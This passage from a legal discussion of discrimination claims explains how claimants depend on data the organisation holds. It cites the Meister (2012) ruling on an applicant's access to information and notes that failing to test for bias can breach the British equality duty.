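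All of these claimants need figures about other people, which the organisation usually holds. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's information about the person hired, although if an employer refuses to disclose anything, a court may count that against it. A claimant who relies on the British equality duty has an easier task, because failing to test for bias can itself breach the duty.
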